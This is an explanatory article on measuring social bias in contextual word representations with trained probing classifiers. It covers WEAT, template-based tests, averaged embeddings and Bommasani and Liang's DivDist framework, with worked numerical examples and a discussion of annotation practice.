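# Measuring social group associations in contextual word representations with trained probing classifiers

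## What does it mean for a word's representation to be associated with a social group?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors inside a language model, without changing the model, to find out what information those vectors contain. Researchers studying social bias can use a probe to measure which groups of people a model's vectors associate with a word, such as whether the vectors for "nurse" are more closely associated with women or with men. Skewed associations can affect how language technology screens job applications and writes about people.

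In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) proposed a trained probing classifier as one of five new bias measures. They take their terms from the social sciences. The target concept is the word or set of words being studied, such as "scientist". The social groups are the two or more categories of people being compared, such as women and men. An association is a systematic link between the target and a whole group, rather than a fact about one person, and its strength is a non-negative number. Psychologists measure associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which infers them from response times. An association alone is not a bias, because Bommasani and Liang define bias relative to a reference distribution, which is the shares of association across groups that would count as no bias.

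### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Programs that process language represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The older kind of representation, the static embedding, gives each word one fixed vector, often a few hundred numbers long. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, describes how a well-known algorithm, word2vec, learns these vectors. It starts with random vectors, guesses a missing word from the words around it, and adjusts the vectors after each wrong guess. After many thousands of guesses, words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. If the training text often mentions nurses in the same surroundings as women, the vector for "nurse" moves closer to the vectors for "she" and "woman".

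Language models such as ELMo and BERT (both 2018) and GPT-2 (2019) compute a new vector, called a contextual representation, for each occurrence of a word. A static embedding gives "nurse" the same vector in "She trained for years as a nurse" and "He trained for years as a nurse". BERT and GPT-2 each give it a different vector in each sentence, because BERT computes the vector from the whole sentence and GPT-2 computes it from the words up to and including "nurse".

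In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) took words that occur in at least five different sentences and compared each word's vectors in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. After correcting for how similar all vectors in a layer are, he found that the best possible single vector could explain, on average, less than 5 percent of the variation among a word's vectors. Words such as "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have several senses, were among those whose vectors varied most. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation comes from the variety of contexts a word appears in, not from its having multiple meanings. The vector for "nurse" can therefore differ from sentence to sentence even when the word's meaning stays the same.

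### Association as closeness to group words

With static embeddings, researchers measured association by asking whether a target's vector lies closer to words for one group than to words for another. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built the Word Embedding Association Test on this quantity. For a word w and two sets of group words A and B, they define

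s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

In their gender tests A holds words such as "female", "woman", "sister" and "she", and B holds the male counterparts.

As a toy example, suppose each vector has two numbers and each group has one word. Let "woman" be (0, 1), "man" be (1, 0) and "nurse" be (3, 4), which has length 5. The cosine of "nurse" with "woman" is 4/5 = 0.8 and with "man" is 3/5 = 0.6, so s = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, a lean towards women. If "carpenter" is (4, 3), then s = −0.2, a lean towards men.

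To compare two sets of targets, Caliskan and colleagues compute an effect size, which is the difference between the sets' mean values of s divided by the standard deviation of s across both sets. They then use a permutation test, which reshuffles the words between the two sets many times, to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large. In GloVe, a static embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, female names were associated with family words and male names with career words, with an effect size of 1.81.

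To check the method against outside data, Caliskan and colleagues computed a standardised version of s for 50 occupations, including nurse and carpenter. Its correlation with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from 2015 US labour statistics, was 0.90. This is good evidence that the vectors contain real information about how a society divides its work, but it doesn't establish how large an effect size should cause concern. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis, also cites a proof by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst that the association test systematically overestimates bias.

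Another weakness of the test is that a static embedding combines all of a word's uses into one vector. Caliskan and colleagues already had to allow for this when they ran the test on first names, because some names, like "Will", are also ordinary English words. They dropped the 20% of names whose vectors looked least like names.

### Why the test does not carry over

The formula for s needs one vector for w, but a contextual model computes a vector for "nurse" only as part of a sentence, and the vector depends on that sentence. Suppose the model computes (3, 4) for "nurse" in the sentence about the woman and (4, 3) in the sentence about the man. Then s is 0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second, and there is no more reason to call one of these values *the* association of "nurse" than the other. The example also understates the problem because it keeps the vectors for "woman" and "man" fixed,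 while in a real model they change with the sentence too.

Cosine similarity is also hard to interpret in these models. Ethayarajh found that in the last layer of GPT-2, two randomly chosen words have an average cosine similarity of almost 1, because all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. This makes cosine similarity a poor way to tell whether "nurse" is closer to "woman" or to "man".

### Three early responses

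Researchers first tried to adapt the old test to contextual representations by placing each word in a fixed sentence template. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) used templates such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there", designed to add as little meaning as possible. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test applies the formulas above to the vector for the entire sentence. The names-and-careers test gave an effect size of 1.74 with GloVe vectors averaged over the sentence and 0.08 with BERT.

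May and colleagues advised against reading this as progress. A test of this kind can detect a bias but cannot show that none exists, and some of the results made little sense. One test pairs mathematics and the arts with male and female words, and another does the same with science and the arts, so their results should roughly agree. But the p-values for the two tests were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. May and colleagues suspected that the templates carried more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity was the wrong measure for such models.

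Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the word's vector instead of the sentence's, arguing that the rest of the sentence can obscure the bias. When they tested GPT for links between male and female names and stereotyped occupations, the sentence vectors gave a significant effect of 1.74, while the word vectors gave an insignificant 0.10. In other tests, only the word vectors showed an effect. Tan and Celis recommended using both, which is prudent but gives the user two results that may conflict.

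There is some evidence that the problem was the cosine measure and not a lack of associations. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) ran a cosine test on BERT in five categories, including gender with careers and race with pleasantness, and found nothing significant. They then hid the first word of sentences such as "he is a programmer" and measured how probable BERT made "he" and "she" in the gap, correcting for each pronoun's probability when "programmer" was also hidden. With this test, they found a significant association in all five categories. The comparison is imperfect because they also replaced many of the original words with common ones like "he" and "she" to keep the sentences grammatical. Still, a model can have gender associations that the cosine test doesn't detect.

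The second response was to average a word's vectors over a sample of sentences that contain it. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) did this in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*. The result is a static embedding, so every older bias test applies to it. With enough sentences, the averaged BERT vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better than word2vec or GloVe did. They also worked much better than the vectors that BERT computes for a word on its own, an input unlike anything in its training.

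Averaged vectors have been less conclusive for social associations. Bommasani and colleagues applied several published bias measures to the averaged vectors of nine sets of model weights, layer by layer, and found the measures highly inconsistent with one another. Averaging can also hide associations that vary between sentences. In the toy case, the average of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (3.5, 3.5), for which s is 0. A word that leans strongly towards women in half its sentences and equally strongly towards men in the other half therefore gets the same score as a word that never leans either way.

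Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, instead kept the variation among a word's vectors in different sentences. They took their sentences from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. A single test uses four sets of words. If each set has five words and each word occurs in only two sentences, there are already 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to choose one vector per word, so they drew 10,000 random combinations and computed the ordinary effect size for each. They then summarized the resulting distribution of effect sizes as a weighted mean, using a method that medical and social researchers use to pool separate studies.

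The same bias varied widely in strength from one draw to the next, and in some tests the pooled effect ran against the stereotype. The pooled effect was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2 for a test that contrasts Mexican American women with European American men. Guo and Caliskan treat Tan and Celis's scores as single draws from such distributions, which would explain why template tests disagreed so often. They also report that the pooled effect was statistically significant in every test, but this is less informative than the spread, because with 10,000 draws from one model even a tiny mean will differ significantly from zero.

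### The "type error"

In the first version of *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) called it a "type error" to give a contextual model a single bias value, as these tests do. In programming, a type error occurs when code supplies the wrong kind of object, such as a word instead of a number. A static embedding is a table with one row per word, so a single number can describe a row's association. A contextual model is a function that turns text into vectors, so its associations depend on the input text. In Bommasani and Liang's example, the gender associations in the same BERT model's vectors will differ when the input is the *New York Times* rather than a misogynistic Reddit forum.

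The objection is right, but it applies to some of the earlier tests more than others. A set of templates is a very small, artificial body of text, so a template score is valid but measures something few people want to know. The objection applies less to Guo and Caliskan, who report the distribution and run every model on the same sentences, which allows a fair comparison between models. But their pooled value depends on both the model and the text, which was Reddit comments from 2014, and news articles might yield a different value. Averaging is also acceptable if the user names the text. Bommasani and Liang keep it on that condition as one of their two measures for contextual representations, though they have a separate concern that the mean may distort the associations in the original vectors.

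### What a probe is

Their other measure, the probe, treats each occurrence of the target word separately and doesn't use the vectors of group words. People read passages that mention the target and label each passage with the group the target is associated with in it, or with none. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the target's vector in that passage.

Bommasani and Liang use a linear classifier, the simplest common kind. For each possible label, it has a constant and a list of weights, one for each entry in the vector. To score a label, it multiplies each entry by the matching weight and adds up the products and the constant. It predicts the label with the highest score. In the toy case, let the weights be (0, 1) for "women", (1, 0) for "men" and (0, 0) for "none", with a constant of 3.5 for "none" and 0 for the others. The vector (3, 4) scores 4 for "women", 3 for "men"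 and 3.5 for "none", so the classifier predicts "women". It predicts "men" for (4, 3) and "none" for (2, 2). The cosine test takes its directions from a list of group words, while the classifier learns its own from a training set of labelled examples. During training, a computer adjusts the weights and constants until the predictions fit the human labels as closely as possible.

According to Ethayarajh, the reasoning behind probes is that if such a simple model can learn to predict a property accurately, the vectors must already contain that property. Researchers had earlier trained linear probes to predict parts of speech from contextual representations almost as accurately as the best dedicated systems. Accuracy has to be measured on a test set of passages not used in training, because a probe can fit its training set even if the vectors don't contain the property. BERT's vectors commonly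 have 768 entries, so a linear classifier with three labels has 2,307 adjustable numbers, which is enough to fit a few dozen labelled sentences by accident. To measure associations, Bommasani and Liang likewise run the probe on new passages and count how many it assigns to each group.

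## How does a probe turn labelled sentences into an association score?

The probe's predictions give a count for each group, and the bias score is calculated from these counts. The example below uses "nurse" as the target concept, women and men as the groups, and invented counts.

### Training the probe

The procedure needs a body of text, a language model and a list of words that stand for the target concept, such as "nurse" and "nurses". Bommasani and Liang build the training set in four steps:

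1. They sample contexts that mention the target. A computer can do this by picking out passages that contain a word from the list. Their default context for measuring bias in text is three sentences long.
2. People read each context and record which group, if any, the target is associated with there.
3. The language model processes each context and computes a vector for every word in it.
4. The researchers keep the target word's vector and discard the rest.

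Each training example is one vector with one label. "The nurse finished her shift at dawn" gives a vector for "nurse" with the label "women", and "The clinic needs another nurse" gives one with the label "none". The probe never receives the word "her", so it can learn from the first example only if the vector for "nurse" contains information about gender. BERT's vector can contain this information, but GPT-2's can only if the text before "nurse" indicates the gender.

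The fourth step needs an extra rule for some words, because models like BERT split rarer words into pieces and compute a vector for each piece. When Bommasani and colleagues built static embeddings from contextual models, they compared four ways to combine the pieces. They took the minimum, maximum or mean of each entry across the pieces' vectors, or used only the last piece's vector. The mean best matched human ratings of word similarity. A probe has a different task, so this result is only indirect guidance.

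Next, a computer fits the linear classifier, which gives each label a score. If z_j is the score for label j, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j | t) = exp(z_j) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all labels k)

Here t is the target word's vector. Training looks for the weights and constants that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the N training examples:

loss = −(1/N) × (sum of log p(y_i | t_i) over i = 1, …, N)

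where t_i is the vector from context i and y_i is the human label. The loss is small when the classifier gives high probability to the labels that people chose.

The toy classifier described earlier gave the vector (3, 4) scores of 4 for "women", 3 for "men" and 3.5 for "none". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.507, 0.186 and 0.307. If the human label is "women", this example adds −log 0.507 = 0.68 to the sum. If the label is "men", it adds 1.68, and training will shift the weights to reduce that. A classifier that gave all three labels equal probability would add 1.10 whatever the label. This way of fitting a linear classifier is a form of logistic regression, a standard method that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in a chapter of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

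### Counting the predictions

The researchers then sample further contexts that mention the target. In the published version, Bommasani and Liang specify that these must not overlap with the training contexts. The model computes the target's vectors as before, but the probe now supplies the labels. The strength of association (SoA) between target T and group G_j is the number of new contexts that the probe assigns to that group:

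SoA(T, G_j) = sum of 1[f(t_i) = G_j] over i = 1, …, M

M is the number of new contexts, f(t_i) is the probe's predicted label for context i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the probe processes 1,000 new contexts for "nurse" and predicts "women" for 400, "men" for 250 and "none" for 350. The association strengths are then 400 for women and 250 for men. Every prediction counts equally, however narrow the margin, so the toy vector (3, 4) adds 1 to the count for women even though the classifier gave "women" a probability of only 0.507.

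Machine learning researchers call this way of estimating how common each label is "classify and count". According to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), it is a weak baseline that any proper method should beat, because its estimates are systematically wrong when the mix of labels in the new data differs from the mix in the training data. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the mathematics for two labels. If a classifier recognises a fraction p⁺ of the positive cases and a fraction p⁻ of the negative ones, counting gives the right answer on average only when the true share of positive cases is

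(1 − p⁻) / (2 − p⁺ − p⁻)

For example, suppose a probe correctly labels 80% of the contexts that people would label "women", but also gives that label to 10% of the others. These errors cancel out when the true share of "women" contexts for a word is one third. When the true share is 60%, the probe's score is 52% on average, and when it is 10%, the score is 17%. Words with very different associations therefore get scores that are too close together.

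A correction called adjusted count subtracts the false positive rate from the observed share, then divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For "nurse", the observed 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 43%.

Bommasani and Liang's formula uses the uncorrected count. One argument for this is that the correction may remove associations that a bias measure should detect. The correction estimates how people would have labelled the new contexts, which is a property of the text. Suppose a model's vectors for nurses of unstated gender resemble its vectors for nurses who are women. The probe will then assign some contexts where gender is unstated to women, and the correction will remove those assignments as errors. However, the uncorrected count doesn't separate such cases from ordinary mistakes by a poorly trained probe.

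### From counts to a bias score

Bommasani and Liang convert the strengths into a bias score with a framework they call DivDist, short for "divergence between distributions". It has three steps:

s = [SoA(T, G_1), …, SoA(T, G_k)]

p = normalize(s)

bias = D(p, p₀)

The vector s lists the strengths for all k groups. The function "normalize" turns them into shares that add up to 1, and D measures how far these shares are from the reference distribution p₀. The user chooses the target, the groups and the reference. By default, Bommasani and Liang normalise by dividing each strength by the total and use the L1 distance for D, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and the reference.

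For "nurse", s is [400, 250] and the total is 650, so the shares are 0.615 for women and 0.385 for men. With a uniform reference of one half each, the score is

|0.615 − 0.5| + |0.385 − 0.5| = 0.231

There is a shortcut for two groups and a uniform reference. Let x be the larger strength and y the smaller. The larger share exceeds one half by x/(x + y) − 1/2 = (x − y) / (2(x + y)), and the smaller share falls short of one half by the same amount. Adding the two gives

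bias = (x − y) / (x + y)

which for "nurse" is 150/650 = 0.231. The score is 0 when the counts are equal and 1 when the probe assigns every context to one group or "none".

A distance has no sign, so 0.231 could mean a lean towards either group. Subtracting the reference share from the women's share shows the direction and gives 0.615 − 0.5 = +0.115, a lean towards women. This signed score is half the size of the L1 distance, and it is the share of contexts that would have to move from women to men to balance the groups. Here that is 11.5% of the 650 contexts, or 75 of them, which would leave 325 for each group. The signed gender scores that Bommasani and Liang report run from −0.5 to 0.5, which fits this scale and not that of the L1 distance.

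The score also depends on the reference, and the choice of reference is partly a value judgement. If the reference were 90% women and 10% men, perhaps to match a country's nursing workforce, the same counts would give an L1 distance of 0.569 and a lean of −0.285, towards men. Bommasani and Liang allow the reference to be an ideal, a social statistic or another set of measurements, such as the shares in a model's training data.

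The researchers also tested other choices for the remaining two functions. Replacing L1 with L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, produced scores that correlated perfectly with the originals, as it must with two groups, because the L2 distance is then always the L1 distance divided by √2. Normalising with softmax instead of division had more effect, and for the probe the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.79. Softmax is a poor fit for raw counts because its result depends on how many contexts were sampled, while the result of division does not. With counts of 400 and 250, softmax would give women a share of almost exactly 1, and with counts of 4 and 2 a share of 0.88.

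Bommasani and Liang prove that several older measures, including the one by Caliskan and colleagues, are special cases of DivDist "up to scaling". The older measures use the difference x − y, which DivDist divides by x + y. Because x + y varies from word to word, the two methods can rank words differently. Suppose "nurse" has cosine similarities of 0.50 and 0.40 with the two groups, and "dancer" has 0.20 and 0.12. The difference is larger for "nurse" (0.10 against 0.08), but the DivDist score is larger for "dancer" (0.25 against 0.11).

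### What happens to the "none" contexts

The score excludes the 350 contexts that the probe labelled "none", because the definition of bias concerns how a target's associations are divided among groups. The label still matters during training, because without it the probe would have to assign every context to women or men, even when the text gives no clue.

Because the score leaves out these contexts, it does not measure how often the target is associated with any group at all. If the probe had predicted "women" for 40 contexts, "men" for 25 and "none" for 935, the score would still be 0.231, but it would be much less certain because it would depend on 65 predictions instead of 650. If the probe predicted "none" every time, the score would be undefined because the total would be zero.

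Question-answering tests face the same problem. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote questions about people from different groups and always included a version of "unknown" among the possible answers. *PakBBQ* (2025), a culturally adapted version of the benchmark, gives the bias score as

2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

If x answers follow the stereotype and y go against it, the score is (x − y) / (x + y), the same formula as before. For ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, the benchmark multiplies this score by one minus the model's accuracy, so a model that usually answers "unknown" scores close to zero.

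The same adjustment would multiply the score for "nurse" by 0.65, the share of contexts that the probe assigned to a group. The result would be 0.15, or 150 of the 1,000 contexts. With 935 "none" predictions, it would be 0.015. Bommasani and Liang do not make this adjustment, so anyone reporting their score should also give the number of "none" predictions.

The "none" contexts may also differ systematically from the others. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) warn that counts can be brittle because writers mention some groups explicitly more often than others, as in "male nurse" and "female nurse". If writers tend to mention a nurse's gender only when the nurse is a man, many of the 350 "none" contexts will be about women, and the shares among the other 650 will understate how strongly the writers associate nursing with women.

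### Three or more groups

The same steps work for any number of groups. For race and ethnicity, Bommasani and Liang use three: White, Hispanic and Asian. The probe then needs four labels, including "none". Suppose that it assigns 330 of 1,000 contexts for "nurse" to White people, 150 to Hispanic people, 120 to Asian people and 400 to no group. The shares and their differences from a uniform reference are:

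| Group | Predictions | Share | Share minus 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 330 | 0.550 | +0.217 |
| Hispanic | 150 | 0.250 | −0.083 |
| Asian | 120 | 0.200 | −0.133 |

The L1 distance is 0.217 + 0.083 + 0.133 = 0.433. A single sign can no longer give the direction, so the separate differences are needed to see which groups the target leans towards. The distance would also be 0.433 if the shares were 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, or if the original shares were in a different order.

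Bias scores for different numbers of groups aren't directly comparable, because the maximum grows with the number of groups. With a uniform reference, the largest possible L1 distance is 1 for two groups and 1.33 for three. Liang and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, so its maximum for k groups is (k − 1)/k, or 0.5 for two and 0.67 for three. Measured by L1 distance, the racial bias of "nurse" (0.433) is almost twice its gender bias (0.231), but dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.325 for race and 0.231 for gender. That puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, though it doesn't establish that equal values are equally serious.

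Bommasani and Liang know of only one older measure that could handle more than two groups, which Manzini and colleagues proposed in 2019, and they argue that its formula is wrong. For "scientist", with "man" and "woman" as the only group words, that measure is proportional to the sum of the two cosine similarities, when bias should depend on their difference. In the toy example from earlier, "nurse" has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 and "carpenter" has 0.6 and 0.8, so both have a sum of 1.4. A word halfway between "woman" and "man" has a slightly higher sum, 1.41, although it leans toward neither.

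### One framework for text and vectors

DivDist can score text, static embeddings and contextual representations because only the first step depends on what is being measured. Once there is a non-negative strength for each group, the other two steps are the same. Bommasani and Liang define five versions:

| Material | Strength of association with a group |
|---|---|
| Text, human labels | Number of contexts that people assign to the group |
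| Text, automated | Number of contexts that contain a word for this group and no word for another group |
| Static embeddings | Cosine similarity between the average target vector and the average group vector |
| Contextual representations, averaged | The same cosine similarity, after averaging each word's vectors over many contexts |
| Contextual representations, probe | Number of contexts that the probe assigns to the group |

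When two sets of measurements share a framework, researchers can use one as the reference for the other. Suppose people label the same 1,000 contexts for "nurse" and assign 350 to women, 300 to men and 350 to neither. Excluding the contexts labelled neither, the text's shares are 0.538 for women and 0.462 for men. The probe's shares of 0.615 and 0.385 are at an L1 distance of 0.154 from this reference, with a lean towards women. The probe therefore associated "nurse" with women more often than the human readers did. Bommasani and Liang use this kind of comparison to ask whether GPT-2's vectors amplify the associations in its training data.

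In the GPT-2 experiment, the shares for the training text came from the automated method, while the probe learns from human labels. Some of the gap between text and vectors could therefore arise because the two methods can label the same sentence differently. In "She thanked the nurse", for example, the automated method counts the nurse as associated with women because of the word "she", while a person might choose "none".

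The score also depends on what is counted. Liang and colleagues score text written by language models in a similar way, but count group words instead of contexts. In their worked example, three generated sentences mention a mathematician. Two of them contain three male words in total ("his", "he" and "his"), and the third contains one female word ("her"). Counting words gives a male share of 0.75 and a total variation distance of 0.25, while counting sentences gives 0.67 and 0.17. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package, includes the word-counting measures, so users may come across either kind of score.

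Scores from counts and scores from cosine similarities are even harder to compare, although both use the same formula. A count can easily be zero for one group, which gives the maximum score of 1. A word's cosine similarities with two groups are usually close to each other, especially in models such as GPT-2, because of the narrow cone that Ethayarajh found. If "nurse" has a cosine of 0.95 with women and 0.93 with men, the shares are 0.505 and 0.495 and the score is only 0.011. Cosines can also be negative, and then dividing by the total doesn't give valid shares. For example, cosines of 0.3 and −0.1 would give "shares" of 1.5 and −0.5 and a score of 2, twice the maximum.

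In Bommasani and Liang's results, the signed score for "carpenter" in BERT's representations of Wikipedia text is −0.384 with the probe and −0.02 with averaged vectors. Both scores indicate an association with men, but the probe's is about nineteen times as large. Cosine similarities tend to produce small scores anyway, so this difference is not evidence that averaging removed most of the association. Comparing how each measure ranks a set of occupations is safer than comparing the sizes of the scores.

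## Who labels the contexts, and what should the labels record?

A probe learns to imitate the people who labelled its training contexts, so its score depends on what they counted as an association. Bommasani and Liang have them record which group, if any, the target is associated with in each context. A strict annotator could take this to mean that the context must contain an explicit sign of the group, such as "she". A less strict one would also infer the group from a person's name, and others might go by stereotypes as well. Three invented sentences show the difference:

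| Sentence | Explicit signs only | Signs and names | Signs, names and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said she was tired." | women | women | women |
| "Nurse Daniel Reed opened the clinic." | none | men | men |
| "The gentle nurse hummed a lullaby." | none | none | women |

With the formula (x − y) / (x + y), the three columns give bias scores of 1, 0 and 0.33 for the same text.

Explicit signs are the safest basis for training a probe. The probe should show whether a model's vectors associate "nurse" with women, even where the text doesn't indicate gender. If annotators label the nurse with the lullaby as a woman, the probe learns this from them, and its score no longer separates the model's associations from theirs. But Bommasani and Liang also use human labels to measure bias in the text itself. For that purpose, an annotator who counts only explicit signs would miss the association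 a writer expresses by repeatedly describing nurses as gentle and engineers as brilliant. Annotators could serve both purposes by recording the group and the kind of evidence for it.

Without such guidance, people interpret the task differently. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) gave nine participants at a French university the records of 100 patients, reduced to facts such as occupation and alcohol use, with signs of gender removed. The participants rated each patient's gender on a seven-point scale with "uncertain" in the middle. Five relied on stereotypes and four favoured neutral answers. Asking people to rate gender invites guesses, but all nine had the same instructions and still differed.

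The answers that labelers can choose from can also affect the labels. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), several AI models that read images almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what a person of unclear gender was doing. When the prompt required a guess between male and female, four models classified hairdressers as male 88–97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. This is another reason to include a "none" label. Similarly, the annotation guidelines in *GRUFF* (2026), a study of how language models handle German pronouns, tell annotators to choose "not sure" instead of guessing when in doubt.

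### Choosing the contexts

The corpus determines which nurses or librarians the annotators read about. Most librarians in the United States are women, but Bommasani and Liang found a lean towards men in Wikipedia text, with signed scores of −0.105 from human labels and −0.333 from the probe. They explain that the librarians in Wikipedia mostly held high-ranking posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which men have usually filled. The scores therefore describe Wikipedia's librarians reasonably well but are a poor guide to librarians in general.

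A program finds contexts in the corpus by matching words, so it doesn't distinguish one use of a word from another. "Carpenter" can be a surname, "pilot" the first episode of a television series, and "nurse" a verb. Bommasani and Liang took their groups and professions from *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018), which excluded "smith" from its regressions because it is a common surname, and "conductor" because it has two meanings. Annotators can discard such contexts from the training set, but nobody reads the new contexts that the probe counts, so a singer called Carpenter may add to the score for carpenters. Some professions on Bommasani and Liang's list, such as "businesswoman" and "policeman", also specify a gender, so the word itself determines the label.

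A longer passage gives annotators more evidence, but the target word's vector may not contain that evidence. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained probes to predict from BERT's vectors what kind of thing a word refers to, such as a food or an organisation. They varied how many neighbouring words BERT was given. The first few on each side helped most, and further words added little. Gender may behave differently, because a pronoun can refer back across sentences. If it behaves the same way, a "she" two sentences after "nurse" will lead annotators to a label that the vector doesn't support, and that label will be noise for the probe.

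### Agreement between annotators

To test whether people apply the labels consistently, Bommasani and Liang recruited five researchers in natural language processing from outside the project. The five labelled 40 contexts for gender, with eight professions as targets, and their agreement was 0.79 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the contexts. Five annotators form ten pairs, so if four choose "women" and one chooses "none", six pairs agree and the context contributes 0.6. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's overall share and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

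Suppose 40% of all labels were "women", 40% "men" and 20% "none". Then Pₑ is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. A kappa of 0.79 means that P is 0.36 + 0.79 × 0.64, or about 0.87, so two annotators would give the same label about 87% of the time.

Bommasani and Liang call this agreement very high, and it shows that people can do the task consistently. But 40 contexts are only five per profession on average, and two of the eight professions, "businessman" and "businesswoman", practically give the gender in the word itself. The five annotators also came from one field. People who share a stereotype will agree when they apply it, so we can't tell from a high kappa which reading of the task they used. The test didn't cover race, which writers seldom mark with words as common as pronouns.

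Agreement also depends on which texts the annotators see. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several language models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists missing context, ambiguous language, and the annotators' gender, race, age and politics among the causes.

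Evidence conflicts on how much annotators' identity matters. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that people inside and outside a targeted group gave significantly different ratings of how toxic a text was. However, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that the best predictor of whether a language model agreed with a human annotator was how much people disagreed about the text, rather than demographic differences. Both studies concern contentious judgements, and identity probably matters less for spotting a pronoun than for judging an insult.

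*Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) uses labels closer to a probe's. Experts, crowd workers and ChatGPT labelled whom online comments were aimed at. Agreement was consistently low for the leftover category, "other", with scores between 0.11 and 0.26. "None" is also a leftover category, so guidelines should define it as carefully as they define the groups.

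### Labels from word lists

Human labels are expensive, so Bommasani and Liang's automated method uses a list of 20 words for each gender to label contexts, such as "she", "mother" and "nieces" for women. The method excludes contexts with words from both lists, such as "The nurse called her brother". In pilot experiments on Wikipedia, this exclusion raised precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and lowered recall (the share of relevant contexts that the method finds) only slightly.

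Bommasani and Liang compared the two kinds of label by scoring eight professions with each and computing the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when both put the professions in the same order. The correlation was 0.731 with one-sentence contexts, 0.814 with two sentences, and 0.898 with three, four or five. They chose three sentences, which also gave the highest value on a second measure of correlation. But eight professions are very few for such a comparison. Moving one profession three places in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.857, so the gain from 0.731 to 0.898 could come from one or two professions.

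A high rank correlation can also hide large differences in the shares. Adding 0.5 to Bommasani and Liang's signed scores for Wikipedia gives the percentage of contexts assigned to women, out of those assigned to either gender:

| Profession | Human labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 87.3 | 59.7 |
| librarian | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| carpenter | 0 | 13.2 |
| businessman | 0 | 15.9 |
| businesswoman | 100 | 95.3 |

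The row for "businessman" is a useful check because nearly every "women" label there must be a mistake. The most likely cause is a pronoun that refers to someone else, as in the earlier example "She thanked the nurse". *Sexist textbooks*, which counted words in a similar way in 1,255 books from 34 countries, warns of the same error. If such mistakes are common, they should make strongly gendered professions look more balanced. All eight professions except "librarian" do have automatic scores closer to zero than their human scores.

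The exclusion rule may distort the shares further. A passage about a woman who nurses men is more likely to contain words from both lists than a passage about a woman who nurses women, so the rule drops more passages about women nursing men. It also drops more long passages, because they are more likely to contain words from both lists. Automatic labels are thus good enough to rank professions by gender, but they understate how strongly the text associates a profession such as nursing with one gender.

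*Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, warns that common agreement statistics can hide this kind of error, where one labelling method systematically assigns a category too often or too rarely. Its remedy is to also report the difference between the shares of items that the two methods assign to the category. This is especially important for a probe because its score is calculated from shares.

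### Surnames as signs of race

Bommasani and Liang's word lists for race and ethnicity consist of 20 surnames for White people, 20 for Asian people and 16 for Hispanic people, with none for Black people. Some surnames are good evidence of ethnicity in the United States. For example, 91% of people named Garcia identify as Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). But Garg and colleagues say they left out a Black group in their own study because the common surnames of Black and White Americans overlap greatly.

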